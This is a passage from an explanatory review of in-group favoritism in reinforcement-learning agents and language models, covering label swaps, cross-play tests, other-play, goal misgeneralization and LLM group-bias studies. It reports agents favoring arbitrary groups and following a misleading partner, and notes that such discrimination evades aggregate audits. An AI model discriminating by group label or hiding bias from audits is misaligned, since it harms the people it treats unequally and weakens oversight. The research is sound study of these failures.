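Brown and Young explain this with a model that resembles theories of how animals learn from rewards. An object's value to the agent is the value of its color plus the value of its shape. Training raises this sum until the agent reliably goes to the object but, as in the two-by-two table, doesn't determine how the sum is divided. The more noticeable feature gets more of the increase. When they fitted the model to a larger set of 298 agents, the feature strengths were about 8.9 for a cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for a diamond. Leaving aside starting values and smaller interactions between features, red would therefore get about a third of the value of a red cross, but more than half the value of a red diamond.

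The order of training also matters. When Brown and Young trained an agent on a red diamond and then on a red cross, it came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Red already predicted the reward, so the agent had little left to learn from the new shape.

If agents learn about partners as they learn about objects, an agent that already follows team color will learn little from helpful behavior while color and helpfulness mark the same partners. This is an extrapolation, because nobody in these mazes could help or refuse to help. But behavior is probably even harder to learn from than shape, as the boat race suggested.

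### Hiding the colors or shuffling them

One way to prevent a preference for a particular color is to show each agent the world from its own side. In games designed by Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, every player saw itself as blue, its teammates as light blue and its opponents as red. Systems that receive lists of facts instead of pictures often do something similar:

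- *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes OpenAI Five, whose input included whether a unit was on its team.
- The StarCraft II agents in *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) received a map that marked each unit as their own, the opponent's or neutral.
- *MARL-GPT* (2026), a more recent model for many different games, uses a team number to separate allies from enemies.

An agent trained this way can't learn *help red*, because it never sees which side is red. Swapping everyone's colors doesn't change its input, so it will always pass that test. But it can still learn to help anyone marked as an ally, whatever that player does. That rule may be easier to learn than *help my color*, since the agent doesn't have to compare two colors. To test for it, researchers would have to show the agent a helpful teammate marked as an opponent.

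Developers can also shuffle the colors during training, as Jaderberg and colleagues did by assigning sides at random. *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) did the same in a two-player version of the arcade game *Space Invaders*. It randomized which agent controlled which colored player in each episode, and a colored bar at the bottom of the screen showed the agent which player it was. In a team game, this shuffling would remove the rule *help red* but leave *help my color*, because the agent could compare its own color with everyone else's.

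*Network Randomization* (2019) randomly changes the colors of the whole image. Things that had the same color before the change still match afterward, so an agent can learn to open a door with a key of the same color. It could learn to recognize teammates by matching colors too. But the method would fail if good and bad objects had the same shape and differed only in color. It would also fail with two teams of identical players if the agent couldn't see its own color.

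To also prevent an agent from learning *help my color*, developers would have to assign colors independently of teams, so that a red agent had a blue teammate about half the time. Training would then include all four combinations of color and behavior, and an agent that followed color would lose reward. But the agent could no longer use color to find its teammates, and it might attack some of them before working out who they were. It might also learn to use another cue instead. In Capture the Flag, teammates start at the same base, so an agent could learn to help whoever started nearby.

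Agents can learn to identify teammates without a marker. *Classifying Ambiguous Identities in Hidden-Role Stochastic Games with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used a card game in which the teams depend on who holds the red tens, and players may keep secret whether they hold one. In one game, an agent gradually became more confident that a player who cooperated with it was its teammate, and less confident that the two who competed against it were. But this agent was built with a separate "relation network" for judging the other players, and an agent without one might not learn to do this.

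## What do unfamiliar teammates show that a label swap does not?

A label swap changes a teammate's color but not its behavior, so the teammate still plays the way the agent's training partners did. An agent could recognize such a teammate by its habits and ignore the color, but rely on color when it meets a player whose habits it doesn't know. To check for this, researchers use a foreign-teammate test, in which they pair a trained agent with partners that took no part in its training.

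Two pairings are especially useful for testing whether an agent responds to a partner's marker or to its behavior. In one, the partner has the familiar marker but behaves in an unfamiliar way, such as a red player that guards the base when the agent's old red teammates always escorted the agent. In the other, the partner has an unfamiliar marker but behaves like an old teammate, such as a green player that escorts the agent. If the agent's cooperation is marker-keyed, meaning that it depends on the partner's marker and not on its behavior, the agent would help the red guard and neglect the green escort. An agent that relied on behavior would help the green escort, and might need time to work out whether the red guard was useful.

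The results can be hard to interpret because trained agents often fail with strangers even when no marker is involved. Most of the evidence for this comes from games in which all players are on the same side.

### Self-play and cross-play

Many agents learn by self-play, or practicing with copies of themselves. A self-play score is the average reward that two players from the same training run earn together. A cross-play score is the average for players from separate runs, and researchers use it as an easy substitute for testing agents with unfamiliar teammates.

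Agents from separate runs often learn different conventions. *ConventionPlay* (2026) describes a convention as a feature of two agents' joint behavior that is enough for them to coordinate if they know it, such as driving on the right. Researchers look for conventions in a cross-play table, which gives the score of every possible pair. Here is an invented one for four agents in a game with a maximum score of 20:

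| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20 | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 18 | 20 | 4 | 10 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 20 | 10 |
| D | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The diagonal holds the self-play scores, which average 17.5. The other cells hold the cross-play scores, which average 9, so the gap is 8.5. A and B score 18 together, so their conventions are probably compatible. A and C each score 20 with a copy of themselves but only 2 together, which suggests that both are skilled but their conventions clash. D scores 10 with everyone, including its own copy, so it is probably just a weak player.

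### Nine levers and an odd one

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, used a simple game to show how self-play goes wrong. Two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. They receive a lever's reward only if they both choose it. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

A self-play agent settles on one of the nine levers that pay 1, because it then earns 1 with its copy every time. Chance during training determines which of the nine it settles on, so two agents from separate runs match about one time in nine and earn an average of 0.11. They would earn 0.9 every time if both chose the odd lever, but self-play doesn't lead them to it because it pays less than the lever each agent already shares with its copy.

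Hu and colleagues proposed a different training goal, which they called other-play. Let *π*¹ and *π*² be the policies of the two players, and let *J*(*π*¹, *π*²) be the average reward they earn together. The two methods look for the policies that maximize these quantities:

- Self-play: *J*(*π*¹, *π*²)
- Other-play: E<sub>*φ*∼Φ</sub> *J*(*π*¹, *φ*(*π*²))

Φ is the set of the game's symmetries, the relabelings that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. Other-play picks one, *φ*, at random and applies it to the second player's policy. E is the average over all the relabelings in Φ.

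In the lever game, the symmetries are the 362,880 ways to shuffle the nine levers that give a reward of 1. The odd lever stays in place because moving it would change the rewards. A policy of pulling one particular lever among the nine gets an average reward of 1/9, because the relabeled partner is equally likely to pull any of them. Pulling the odd lever gives 0.9 under every shuffle. Hu and colleagues ran the training 30 times, giving each player its own random relabeling. The other-play agents chose the odd lever and received 0.9, both in training and with partners from other runs.

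Choosing the odd lever works only if the partner also chooses it. With a partner trained by self-play, it earns nothing, while picking at random among the other nine levers would earn 0.11 on average. So an agent's score in a foreign-teammate test depends on which teammates the researchers choose.

Other-play could stop two agents from settling on a rule such as "the red player leads". But it would leave the rule "help my color" in place, as would shuffling the team colors.

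### Colors that only old partners understand

Hu and colleagues then used Hanabi, a cooperative card game with five colors and a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and must play the cards of each color in order. A player can spend a turn on a hint that points out all of a partner's cards of one color or one number. The colors are interchangeable, so shuffling them is a symmetry of the game.

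The researchers trained 12 agents with each of four methods and had every pair play 10,000 games. Two of the methods also trained agents to predict whether each of their cards was playable.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The standard agents played almost perfectly with their training partners but were almost useless with anyone else. One of them hinted the fifth color to mean "discard your first card", while its partner from another run took this to mean "play your second card". Other-play removes such conventions, because a code based on one color fails when each player sees the colors shuffled differently. But it still allows a code in which a hint of *any* color means "play your fifth card", and one of the other-play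 agents used that code. Arbitrary colors were not the only problem, since card prediction alone raised the cross-play score more than other-play alone did.

The Hanabi results show that an agent can give an arbitrary color a meaning that nobody outside its training run knows. This is not favoritism, because the colors in Hanabi belong to cards, not players.

Twenty members of a board game club also played one game with an agent trained with both additions and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so its cross-play score was a poor guide to how it would do with people.

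### Agreeing without shared labels

Hu and colleagues argued that other-play is the best method for two developers who can agree on how to train their agents but have no shared names for the levers or colors. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, formalized this situation as a game. Each developer receives a randomly relabeled copy of the same problem and trains a pair of agents on it. One agent from each developer then plays in the original problem. Treutlein and colleagues found that other-play isn't always optimal in this game, because several incompatible policies can tie for the best score.

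Their example has two levers and two rounds. A pair gains 1 point for matching and loses 1 for failing to match, and each player sees the other's first choice before the second round. Without shared labels, the players must choose at random in the first round, so they match half the time and average zero. If they matched, they can guarantee another match by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they didn't match, they choose at random again. Both plans average 0.5 points over the two rounds. But if one player repeats and the other switches after a match, they are certain to miss in the second round, and the pair averages −0.5 overall. The two plans score equally under other-play, and in experiments some training runs produced one and some the other.

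Treutlein and colleagues proved that a shared rule for breaking ties fixes the problem. They were not satisfied with this solution, because the rule can be arbitrary and they wanted to avoid arbitrary agreements. They suggest letting developers share general ideas about training but not code, parameters or random seeds. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) tested how much such details matter, using several versions of other-play in the cooperative card game Yokai. Agents from different versions coordinated about as well as agents from the same version.

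A newer method doesn't need a list of symmetries. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) proves that, in a simplified setting, rewarding agents strongly enough for acting randomly leads every training run to the same policy. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents trained this way scored 24.48 in self-play and 24.43 in cross-play in Hanabi. But they scored only 11.64 with bots trained on games between people, and 4.41 with a bot that follows conventions popular among human players. The agents all used the same convention, so cross-play between them could not reveal that outsiders didn't share it.

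### A partner that led the wrong way

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a clear example of a partner that looks familiar but behaves in an unfamiliar way. An agent had to visit colored spheres in an order that changed between episodes, gaining reward for each correct sphere and losing reward for each wrong one. In training, an expert bot often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it.

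Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this bot too, losing more and more reward, and did much worse than an agent that moved at random. It could observe its past reward, so it could have noticed the problem. After the first penalty or two, it should have left the bot and explored for itself.

The developers had never rewarded the agent for following anyone. But whenever a partner was present in training, it took the correct path, so following it earned the same reward as visiting the right spheres. The agent never needed to check whether a partner was competent. Similarly, agents in the boat race didn't learn to use the crown when color already identified every good rower.

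The agent's training also encouraged it to pay attention to its partner, by giving it the extra task of predicting where the expert was. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), which introduced the agent, lists a bias toward attending to the expert among the ingredients the agent needed to learn from others. An agent trained without the prediction task might have depended less on its partner.

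It is also unclear which cue the agent was following, because the misleading bot both looked like the expert and moved purposefully from sphere to sphere as the expert had. Researchers could separate these cues by changing the expert's appearance while keeping it on the correct path. Shah and colleagues relay the suggestion to train with a wider range of partners, so that the agent has to learn whom to follow.

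For comparison, they also turned the agent's view upside down. The agent got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent, so it had lost its skill. The agent that followed the misleading bot, by contrast, still moved skillfully around obstacles on its way to the wrong spheres.

### Why agents fail with strangers

An agent may do badly with an unfamiliar partner without being biased against it. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) give three possible causes of a gap between self-play and cross-play. The agent may have learned to play badly, its conventions may clash with its partner's, or it may be brittle, meaning it can't cope with harmless differences in how a partner plays.

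A guessing game illustrates brittleness. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice presses one of several buttons, which lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other. Whichever button she presses, Bob could tell which animal it is by whether the bulb's number is odd or even. But a Bob that trains with one Alice sees only the bulbs for her usual button, and often fails with an Alice that presses another. A Bob that trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner.

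Brittleness also explained much of the poor cross-play in Overcooked, a popular test of coordination in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. Gessler and colleagues started training episodes from situations that had arisen when agents from different runs played together. Each agent still practiced only with itself, so it couldn't learn another agent's conventions. In one kitchen, the average cross-play score rose from 59 to 140, and in another it rose from 138 to 193, close to the self-play score of 200. Cross-play scores in this game had therefore depended in large part on whether agents could handle unfamiliar situations, not only on coordination.

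Training on many layouts helps agents cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained agents by self-play on a constantly changing set of layouts. In a simple game where two players must go to different squares, these agents scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners, while a player that always responded perfectly would have scored 0.955. On 100 new layouts of the cooking game Overcooked, agents trained on only one layout scored zero, while the agents with varied training could still cooperate, even with new partners.

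Training in varied surroundings doesn't remove conventions entirely. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, used a game in which two players must meet at one of two goals. When both the partner and the goal locations were new, agents trained with the method used by Jha and colleagues scored about half as much as agents that had also practiced with varied partners. The agents that had practiced with varied partners also scored highest in Overcooked with 73 human participants.

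These agents seem to have learned something about their partners. Zhang and colleagues could predict better than chance, from an agent's internal state, whether its partner was at an early, middle or late stage of training, and the prediction improved during the episode. In one situation, the agent put an onion in the nearest pot when its partner was skilled, but finished off a soup in another pot when its partner was a beginner. The agent had no marker of its partner's skill and was adapting to the partner's behavior. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) found that agents kept much less information about a partner's abilities when they couldn't influence which task the partner did.

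### Programs that cooperate with strangers

Gessler and colleagues built new kitchens where incompatible conventions are a real obstacle. Only one cook can see the recipe, so the other has to learn it from the first cook's actions. In some kitchens, the two must work out a signal during the game, using feedback on whether they delivered the right dish.

None of the methods Gessler and colleagues tried could do this well with strangers. Chirra and colleagues found that recent AI coding agents can. They asked a language model to write a program that would play well with programs written independently. The model had two hours to test and revise its program, but could test it only with copies or with partners it wrote itself. These are the scores in the simpler of the kitchens that require a new signal:

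| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard self-play | 145 | −81 |
| Self-play with varied starting situations | 161 | −55 |
| Other-play | 121 | −3 |
| Practice with a population of agents | 35 | 6 |
| Programs by GPT-6 Astra | 161 | 155 |
| Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 | 174 | 172 |

Programs by different models also worked well together. In a version of Yokai with imperfect memory, programs by Fable 5.1 scored 6.9 with programs from other runs, above the 5.7 that pairs of people averaged. This ability is recent. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tested older models such as GPT-5.2 on simpler games, and programs from separate runs often used incompatible strategies, even though the models were told to write programs that would work with others.

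Language models learn from much of the same text, so the programs they write may differ less from one another than agents trained from scratch do. Chirra and colleagues checked whether the models already knew the kitchens. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six, but its programs had higher cross-play scores than all the earlier methods. The programs also cooperated well in two newly designed kitchens. Memorized solutions therefore can't explain much of the result, but a shared sense of what a sensible partner would do might explain it.

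Hanabi scores can depend heavily on whether teammates share conventions, even when skill is not the problem. Programs written by Fable 5.1 scored 14.87 with the bot that follows human conventions. After the model received a written description of those conventions, its new programs scored 20.25, close to the 21.05 the bot scored with a copy of itself.

### Testing strangers in both colors

The main objection to a foreign-teammate test is that it changes too much at once. If a red agent does badly with a blue stranger, the reason could be the color, an unfamiliar convention or the stranger's lack of skill. Researchers can separate these by also swapping the stranger's color.

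Suppose the agent is red, and researchers test it with an old teammate and with a stranger, each shown once in red and once in blue. Both partners are skilled and helpful, but the stranger has different habits. The table uses invented numbers to show how often four kinds of agent might help.

| What the agent relies on | Old teammate, red | Old teammate, blue | Stranger, red | Stranger, blue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
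| Color | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Old teammates' habits | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Any helpful behavior | 90% | 90% | 85% | 85% |
| Habits if familiar, otherwise color | 90% | 90% | 80% | 20% |

Only color differs between the red stranger and the blue stranger, so a difference in how well an agent does with them can't come from skill or convention. The agent that relies on its old teammates' habits fails equally with both, so its problem isn't color. The agent in the bottom row would pass a label swap on its old teammate and do well with a red stranger, so only comparing the two strangers shows that it uses color.

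If the agent fails with strangers of both colors, a cross-play table can help explain why by showing whether the strangers score well with their own copies, and so have the skill to play. If they do, training the agent from more varied starting situations, as Gessler and colleagues did, would help show whether it is brittle or has an incompatible convention. Researchers should also record whom the agent tries to help, as in a label swap, because an agent that trusts every red player may try to help a red stranger and still score badly if their conventions clash.

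The unfamiliar teammate may also respond to colors. If it learned in training to avoid blue players, turning it blue could change how it sees itself and its partner, and therefore how it plays. Researchers can prevent this by changing the color only in the image that the tested agent receives. The teammate's own image stays the same, so any change in play must start with the tested agent.

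## Do language models favor a group they are told they belong to?

A language model assigned to the blue team has already been trained on a great deal of text about families, armies, football clubs and political parties, and probably about the Bristol experiments too. This makes its favoritism harder to explain than that of an agent trained from scratch.

### "We are" and "They are"

Researchers can test whether a model favors "us" over "them" without assigning it to a group. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) gave 77 language models the words "We are" or "They are" and let them finish the sentence. The detailed figures here come from their 2023 preprint, which covered 56 models.

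Each model wrote about two thousand sentences, and a separate program classified them as positive, neutral or negative. GPT-2 Large, for example, wrote "We are a group of talented young people", which counted as positive. Hu and colleagues said a model showed in-group solidarity if its "We are" sentences were more often positive than its "They are" sentences, and out-group hostility if its "They are" sentences were more often negative.

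The preprint measures both with odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Across models, the odds of a positive sentence were 1.93 times as high after "We are", and the odds of a negative sentence were 2.15 times as high after "They are". The preprint describes these results as "93% more likely" and "115% more likely", which is easy to misread as a comparison of probabilities. If 40 percent of "They are" sentences were positive, an odds ratio of 1.93 would mean that 56 percent of "We are" sentences were positive, only 1.4 times the share.

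Of the 56 models, 52 showed solidarity and 50 showed hostility. Human writing shows similar biases, with odds ratios of 1.68 for solidarity and 1.69 for hostility in four large collections of web text that developers use to train models. Tech Policy Press reports in *New research finds large language models exhibit social identity bias* that people chatting with models also showed both biases, with hostility the stronger.

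Instruction-tuned models were generally less biased than base models, which have only learned to continue text. But Hu and colleagues had to add sentences from the web as context for many of the tuned models, because chat models kept giving the same few answers to a bare "We are". Of the few models that could handle both prompts, one was less biased with the added context and another was more biased, so some of the gap between base and tuned models may come from the prompt. Comparing tuned and untuned models of the same size gives better evidence of the effect of tuning, which lowered hostility in that comparison but had no clear effect on solidarity.

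### Changing what the model reads

To test whether the bias comes from training text, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) several small models on Twitter posts by US Republicans and Democrats. The odds ratio rose from 1.86 to 4.61 for solidarity and from 1.82 to 6.50 for hostility.

They then fine-tuned one small model, GPT-2, on edited versions of the posts. Removing half of the positive sentences about "us" or half of the negative ones about "them" made little difference. Removing all sentences of both kinds reduced the biases to about the original model's level or lower, and solidarity almost disappeared.

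This shows that training text can cause the bias, since only the text changed. The result is somewhat expected, because the researchers removed the kinds of sentences that their measure counts. A model trained without cheerful sentences about "us" will write fewer of them. Savcisens (2025), in *Large language models act as if they are part of a group*, also thinks the models probably picked up the bias from their training data.

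However, this study identified the groups only by pronouns. Nobody told the models who "we" were, and nobody gained or lost anything from what they wrote. Companies and clubs also introduce themselves with "We are", and they rarely describe themselves negatively, so some of the warmth toward "us" may be the tone of advertising. One model continued the phrase with an apology to customers for an inconvenience, apparently writing as a business.

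### Giving the model an identity

In *I Am Not Them*, Dong, Zhunis and colleagues (2026) assigned language models social identities, including political and gender identities. The models favored their assigned group and were biased against the other group about as strongly, whereas Balliet and colleagues found that people mainly help their own group rather than act against the other. Telling a model to adopt a group's identity could also counteract its existing bias against that group.

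These are not minimal groups. A model playing a Republican has been trained on a lot of what Republicans write about Democrats, and it may be imitating that writing accurately.

*Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B respond to conflicting answers from two peers. Each model received a one-sentence persona, such as a software engineer who values evidence, and answered a multiple-choice question. It then saw one answer from a peer with a similar persona and a different answer from a peer with a dissimilar one, and gave a final answer. The researchers generated the peers' personas at set levels of similarity from 0 to 1.

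When both peers were wrong, the models adopted the similar peer's answer more often, and the difference grew with the gap in similarity between the peers. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, it rose from 4 to 21 percentage points for GPT-4o and from 0 to 36 for Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o's accuracy on the same test shows what happened when one of the peers was right:

| Gap in similarity between the peers | Both peers wrong | Only the dissimilar peer right | Only the similar peer right |
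| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 (smallest) | 60.5% | 71.9% | 72.9% |
| 1.0 (largest) | 52.8% | 58.0% | 87.0% |

When the gap was smallest, a correct answer helped about equally whichever peer gave it. When the gap was largest, a correct answer raised accuracy by 34 points if it came from the similar peer and by 5 points if it came from the dissimilar one.

Similarity mattered much less when only one peer spoke. GPT-4o then adopted a wrong answer 38 percent of the time from a similar peer and 31 percent from a dissimilar one. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 76 and 73 percent. Qwen3-8B usually followed a single peer of either kind, and the persona mainly affected which peer it followed when two disagreed.

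The preference was also stronger in subjects where GPT-4o was less accurate (the correlation between accuracy and bias was −0.70 across 57 subjects). Hiding the peers' personas largely removed the bias. Telling the model to judge answers by their correctness and not by who gave them reduced the bias more than two longer procedures in which the model argued both sides or consulted imaginary advisers.

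However, a persona can carry real information. In Lei and colleagues' sample prompt, the software engineer's similar peer is a data scientist, and the dissimilar one is an artist who prefers intuition to technical analysis. On a technical question, listening to the data scientist might be sensible, and would then be statistical discrimination. The researchers drew the starting personas from a large and varied collection, so the dissimilar peer must have been better qualified in many trials, but they don't report those trials separately.

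Billig and Tajfel removed similarity by assigning people to groups with a coin toss. *Truth or Tribe* tests similarity without any named groups, so it can't show what an arbitrary label would do.

### Kappas and Tilons

Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, gave agents meaningless group labels. Each simulation had 20 agents running on the same model, ten in a group called Kappa and ten in a group called Tilon. The agents also had short personality descriptions, such as "diplomatic and fair", which Lee shuffled between simulations.

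A simulation lasted 500 turns. In each turn, the program paired one agent with a random partner, and the agent chose one of six actions. Every agent had a trust score for every other agent, which started at 0.5 and could range from 0 to 1. The model didn't decide how much to trust anyone. Fixed rules changed the scores after each action:

| Action | Change in the agent's trust in its partner | Change in the partner's trust in the agent |
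| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Compliment | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Offer an alliance | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Stay neutral | 0 | 0 |
| Gossip about a third agent | −0.05 | 0 |
| Criticize | −0.15 | −0.15 |

Hearing gossip about an agent also lowered the listener's trust in that agent. Before each action, the model saw its own trust scores, a summary of its past interactions and the partner's name.

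Lee ran six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Each model went through three conditions, 20 times each:

- *Hidden*: the prompt never gave the partner's group.
- *Visible*: the prompt gave the group of the agent, its partner and everyone on the list of trust scores.
- *Scarcity*: labels were visible, and an agent could cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in every ten of its own turns.

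When labels were visible, all six models treated their own group better. In one pair of consecutive turns, a Kappa agent running on Qwen3 met a Tilon and then another Kappa. Although its trust in each was 0.50, it gave the Tilon a neutral greeting and the Kappa a compliment.

Lee measured a trust gap, an agent's average trust in its own group minus its average trust in the other. The table shows these gaps and the main differences in how often agents chose a given action toward each group. The last two columns show variants of the visible condition. In the "two labels" variant, the model saw only its own group and its partner's.

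| Model | In-group minus out-group, in percentage points | Trust gap, labels visible | Trust gap, two labels | Trust gap, scarcity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 | Cooperate +15.8, compliment +14.6, neutral −30.1 | 0.100 | 0.070 | 0.062 |
| Falcon | Alliance +3.8, neutral −13.8 | 0.046 | 0.022 | 0.043 |
| Mistral | Neutral −13.7 | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.013 |
| Llama | Compliment +11.9, neutral −11.5 | 0.033 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
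| Gemma | Neutral −12.0 | 0.033 | 0.025 | 0.031 |
| OLMo | Cooperate +6.3 | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.000 |

A general liking for the name Kappa can't explain these gaps. It would make Kappas favor their own group and Tilons favor the other group, and these effects would cancel out because the groups were the same size.

When labels were hidden, agents could not tell who was in their group, so they could not favor it. Every model's gap was within 0.008 of zero, which is a useful check that the program itself creates no gap. Lee takes this result as support for a theory in social psychology that a group identity affects behavior only when something brings it to mind. But it provides little evidence about what brings an identity to mind, because the agents could not have favored their group either way.

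Agents showed favoritism almost entirely by withholding kindness from the other group. They rarely criticized or gossiped about anyone. Agents running on Falcon trusted their own group about as much as agents with hidden labels trusted everybody (0.670 and 0.671), but they trusted the other group less (0.624).

Lee also reports standardized effects of *d* = 0.84 to 4.52. These can't be compared with the 0.32 that Balliet and colleagues found in people, because Lee divided by the variation between repeated simulations. Each simulation averages over 20 agents and 500 turns, which makes that variation small and the standardized effects large.

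### Does repeating the labels matter?

In the visible condition, the prompt could contain up to 21 group labels, because the list of trust scores had one for each of the other 19 agents. People in a minimal group experiment usually get far fewer reminders of group membership. Lee therefore removed the labels from the list, leaving only the agent's own label and its partner's.

All six models still favored their own group with only two labels. The trust gap's increase over the hidden condition was between 34 percent (Llama) and 80 percent (Mistral) as large as with all the labels. For OLMo, the remaining gap was tiny. Repeating the labels therefore strengthens the effect in most of the models.

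### Why scarcity didn't make it worse

In Lee's simulation, scarcity did not significantly increase the trust gap in any of the six models, although Sherif's summer camp experiments suggest that competition over something scarce should increase favoritism. The average gap was smaller under scarcity in all six. Lee tested only for an increase, but the decreases for Qwen3, Llama and Mistral are each at least three times their standard error, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

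The limit on cooperation explains some of the decrease. When an agent tried to cooperate after using up its allowance, the program changed the action to neutral, whichever group the partner belonged to. OLMo's cooperation fell from 68 percent of turns to about 23 percent, so it had fewer cooperative actions to divide unequally between the groups. Llama had rarely cooperated even before the limit. Under scarcity, it complimented both groups more often, and the difference between the groups shrank from 11.9 to 5.3 points.

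The scarcity was also mild, because each agent had its own allowance and a Kappa who cooperated took nothing away from the Tilons. Lee's result therefore doesn't show how language models would behave if their groups were competing.

### Why action counts missed the bias

A developer who counted how often these agents complimented, cooperated or criticized would see nothing that looked harmful. Making the labels visible didn't increase criticism or gossip in any model, and the share of Llama's turns spent on each action changed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

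An agent can favor its own group with almost no change in how many compliments it gives overall. Suppose it has nine possible partners in its own group and ten in the other. Whether it compliments 85 percent of each group, or 91 percent of its own and 79 percent of the other, it compliments about 85 percent of all its partners.

Audits that look only at totals miss this discrimination, which Lee calls invisible to standard audits and a serious problem for the oversight of AI systems. It is easy to detect by counting the actions separately for each group, since the same log records who received each action. Detection is harder when the developer doesn't know which groups the agents are responding to.

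### How the trust rules add up small differences

The trust gaps depend on Lee's rules as well as on the models. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, so in 500 turns each pair meets about 2.6 times. A compliment from either agent raises the trust of both by 0.15. Llama's agents were 11.9 percentage points more likely to compliment a partner from their own group. The expected trust gap is therefore:

2.6 × 0.119 × 0.15 ≈ 0.046

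The actual gap was 0.033. It was probably smaller than expected because trust can't go above 1, so compliments to a fully trusted partner have no effect. If a compliment raised only the speaker's trust, the expected gap would be half as large. Larger rewards for compliments, or more turns, would at first increase it.

Lee's estimate of the amplification is much higher. It comes from a separate simulation with simple programmed agents, and equals a trust gap of about 0.012 for each percentage point of difference in treatment. At that rate, Llama's trust gap would be about 0.14, four times the actual gap. The predicted and actual gaps look closer in Lee's comparison because it combines the difference in compliments under scarcity (5.3 points) with the trust gap without scarcity.

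Lee also describes the gap as compounding, but most of its growth seems to be simple addition. The sum above assumes no compounding and still gives a larger gap than the real one. Some compounding could still happen, because the agents see their trust scores and might be kinder to those they already trust.

The gap was still growing after 500 turns, and Lee expects it to be larger in systems that run for longer. In this simulation, however, the gap would eventually close if the agents kept behaving the same way. They were almost never hostile, so trust nearly always went up, and they would reach full trust in their own group first and in the other group later. The gap follows the same course under the simplified learning rule for Köster and colleagues' red and blue agents. It could persist in a system where trust fades, or where agents stop dealing with those they trust less.

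### A single division of points

Lee's later paper, *Toward a social psychology of AI* (2026), comes closer to the Bristol procedure. According to Chen's *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), the experimenter sorted agents into arbitrarily labeled groups, and then the agent made a single allocation without giving anything up. The agents favored their own group. Chen also cites the paper as evidence that the effect is stronger among members of a minority.

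The Bristol boys also gave away money without losing any of their own, so letting models give without losing anything is consistent with the original method. But it limits what we can conclude from the result about more serious decisions, because Chen found that a bare label has less effect when the giver has to give something up, and that some frontier models divide the points evenly.

### Human text, role-play or obedience?

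Lee believes that the models absorbed group loyalty from human writing. The sentence completions support this explanation best, because a base model that continues "They are" has no assigned identity to act out and no request to follow. A reason Qwen3 gave in Lee's simulation also supports it. Qwen3 chose a neutral action toward an agent from the other group and explained, "Since we are from rival groups and have no prior interaction", but the rivalry was not in the prompt, which only mentioned two groups.

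Such explanations are weak evidence about how the model decided. Lee's prompt asked for the action first and the reason last in each reply, so the model wrote its reason after choosing. When labels were visible, the reasons mentioned a group label in 7 to 31 percent of turns, depending on the model. Lee interprets these mentions as deliberate reasoning about groups, but some may be justification after the fact.

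Role-play is another possible source of favoritism. A model told that it is a Kappa may only be writing what a Kappa in a story would do. Lee's prompt encouraged this by giving each agent a personality and asking for an "in-character message". *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) shows that assigning a character can change how a model responds to a minimal group task. Without an assigned personality, gpt-oss-120B refused to divide the points in 10 to 24 percent of trials, depending on the version of the task, compared with fewer than 5 percent when it had an agreeable or disagreeable personality. When it did divide them, it showed at most about half as much favoritism with the disagreeable personality as in the other conditions.

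The model may also favor its group because it is trying to follow instructions. If a prompt contains little besides two group names, a helpful model could reasonably infer that the user wants the names to affect its answer. Critics raised the same worry about the boys in the Bristol experiments.

To test whether the agents were following a hint, Lee repeated the simulations with a prompt that stressed group cohesion and competition. Lee argues that if they were, this stronger hint should have made them more biased. Instead, the trust gap shrank for four of the six models. It disappeared for Mistral and fell from 0.033 to 0.004 for Llama.

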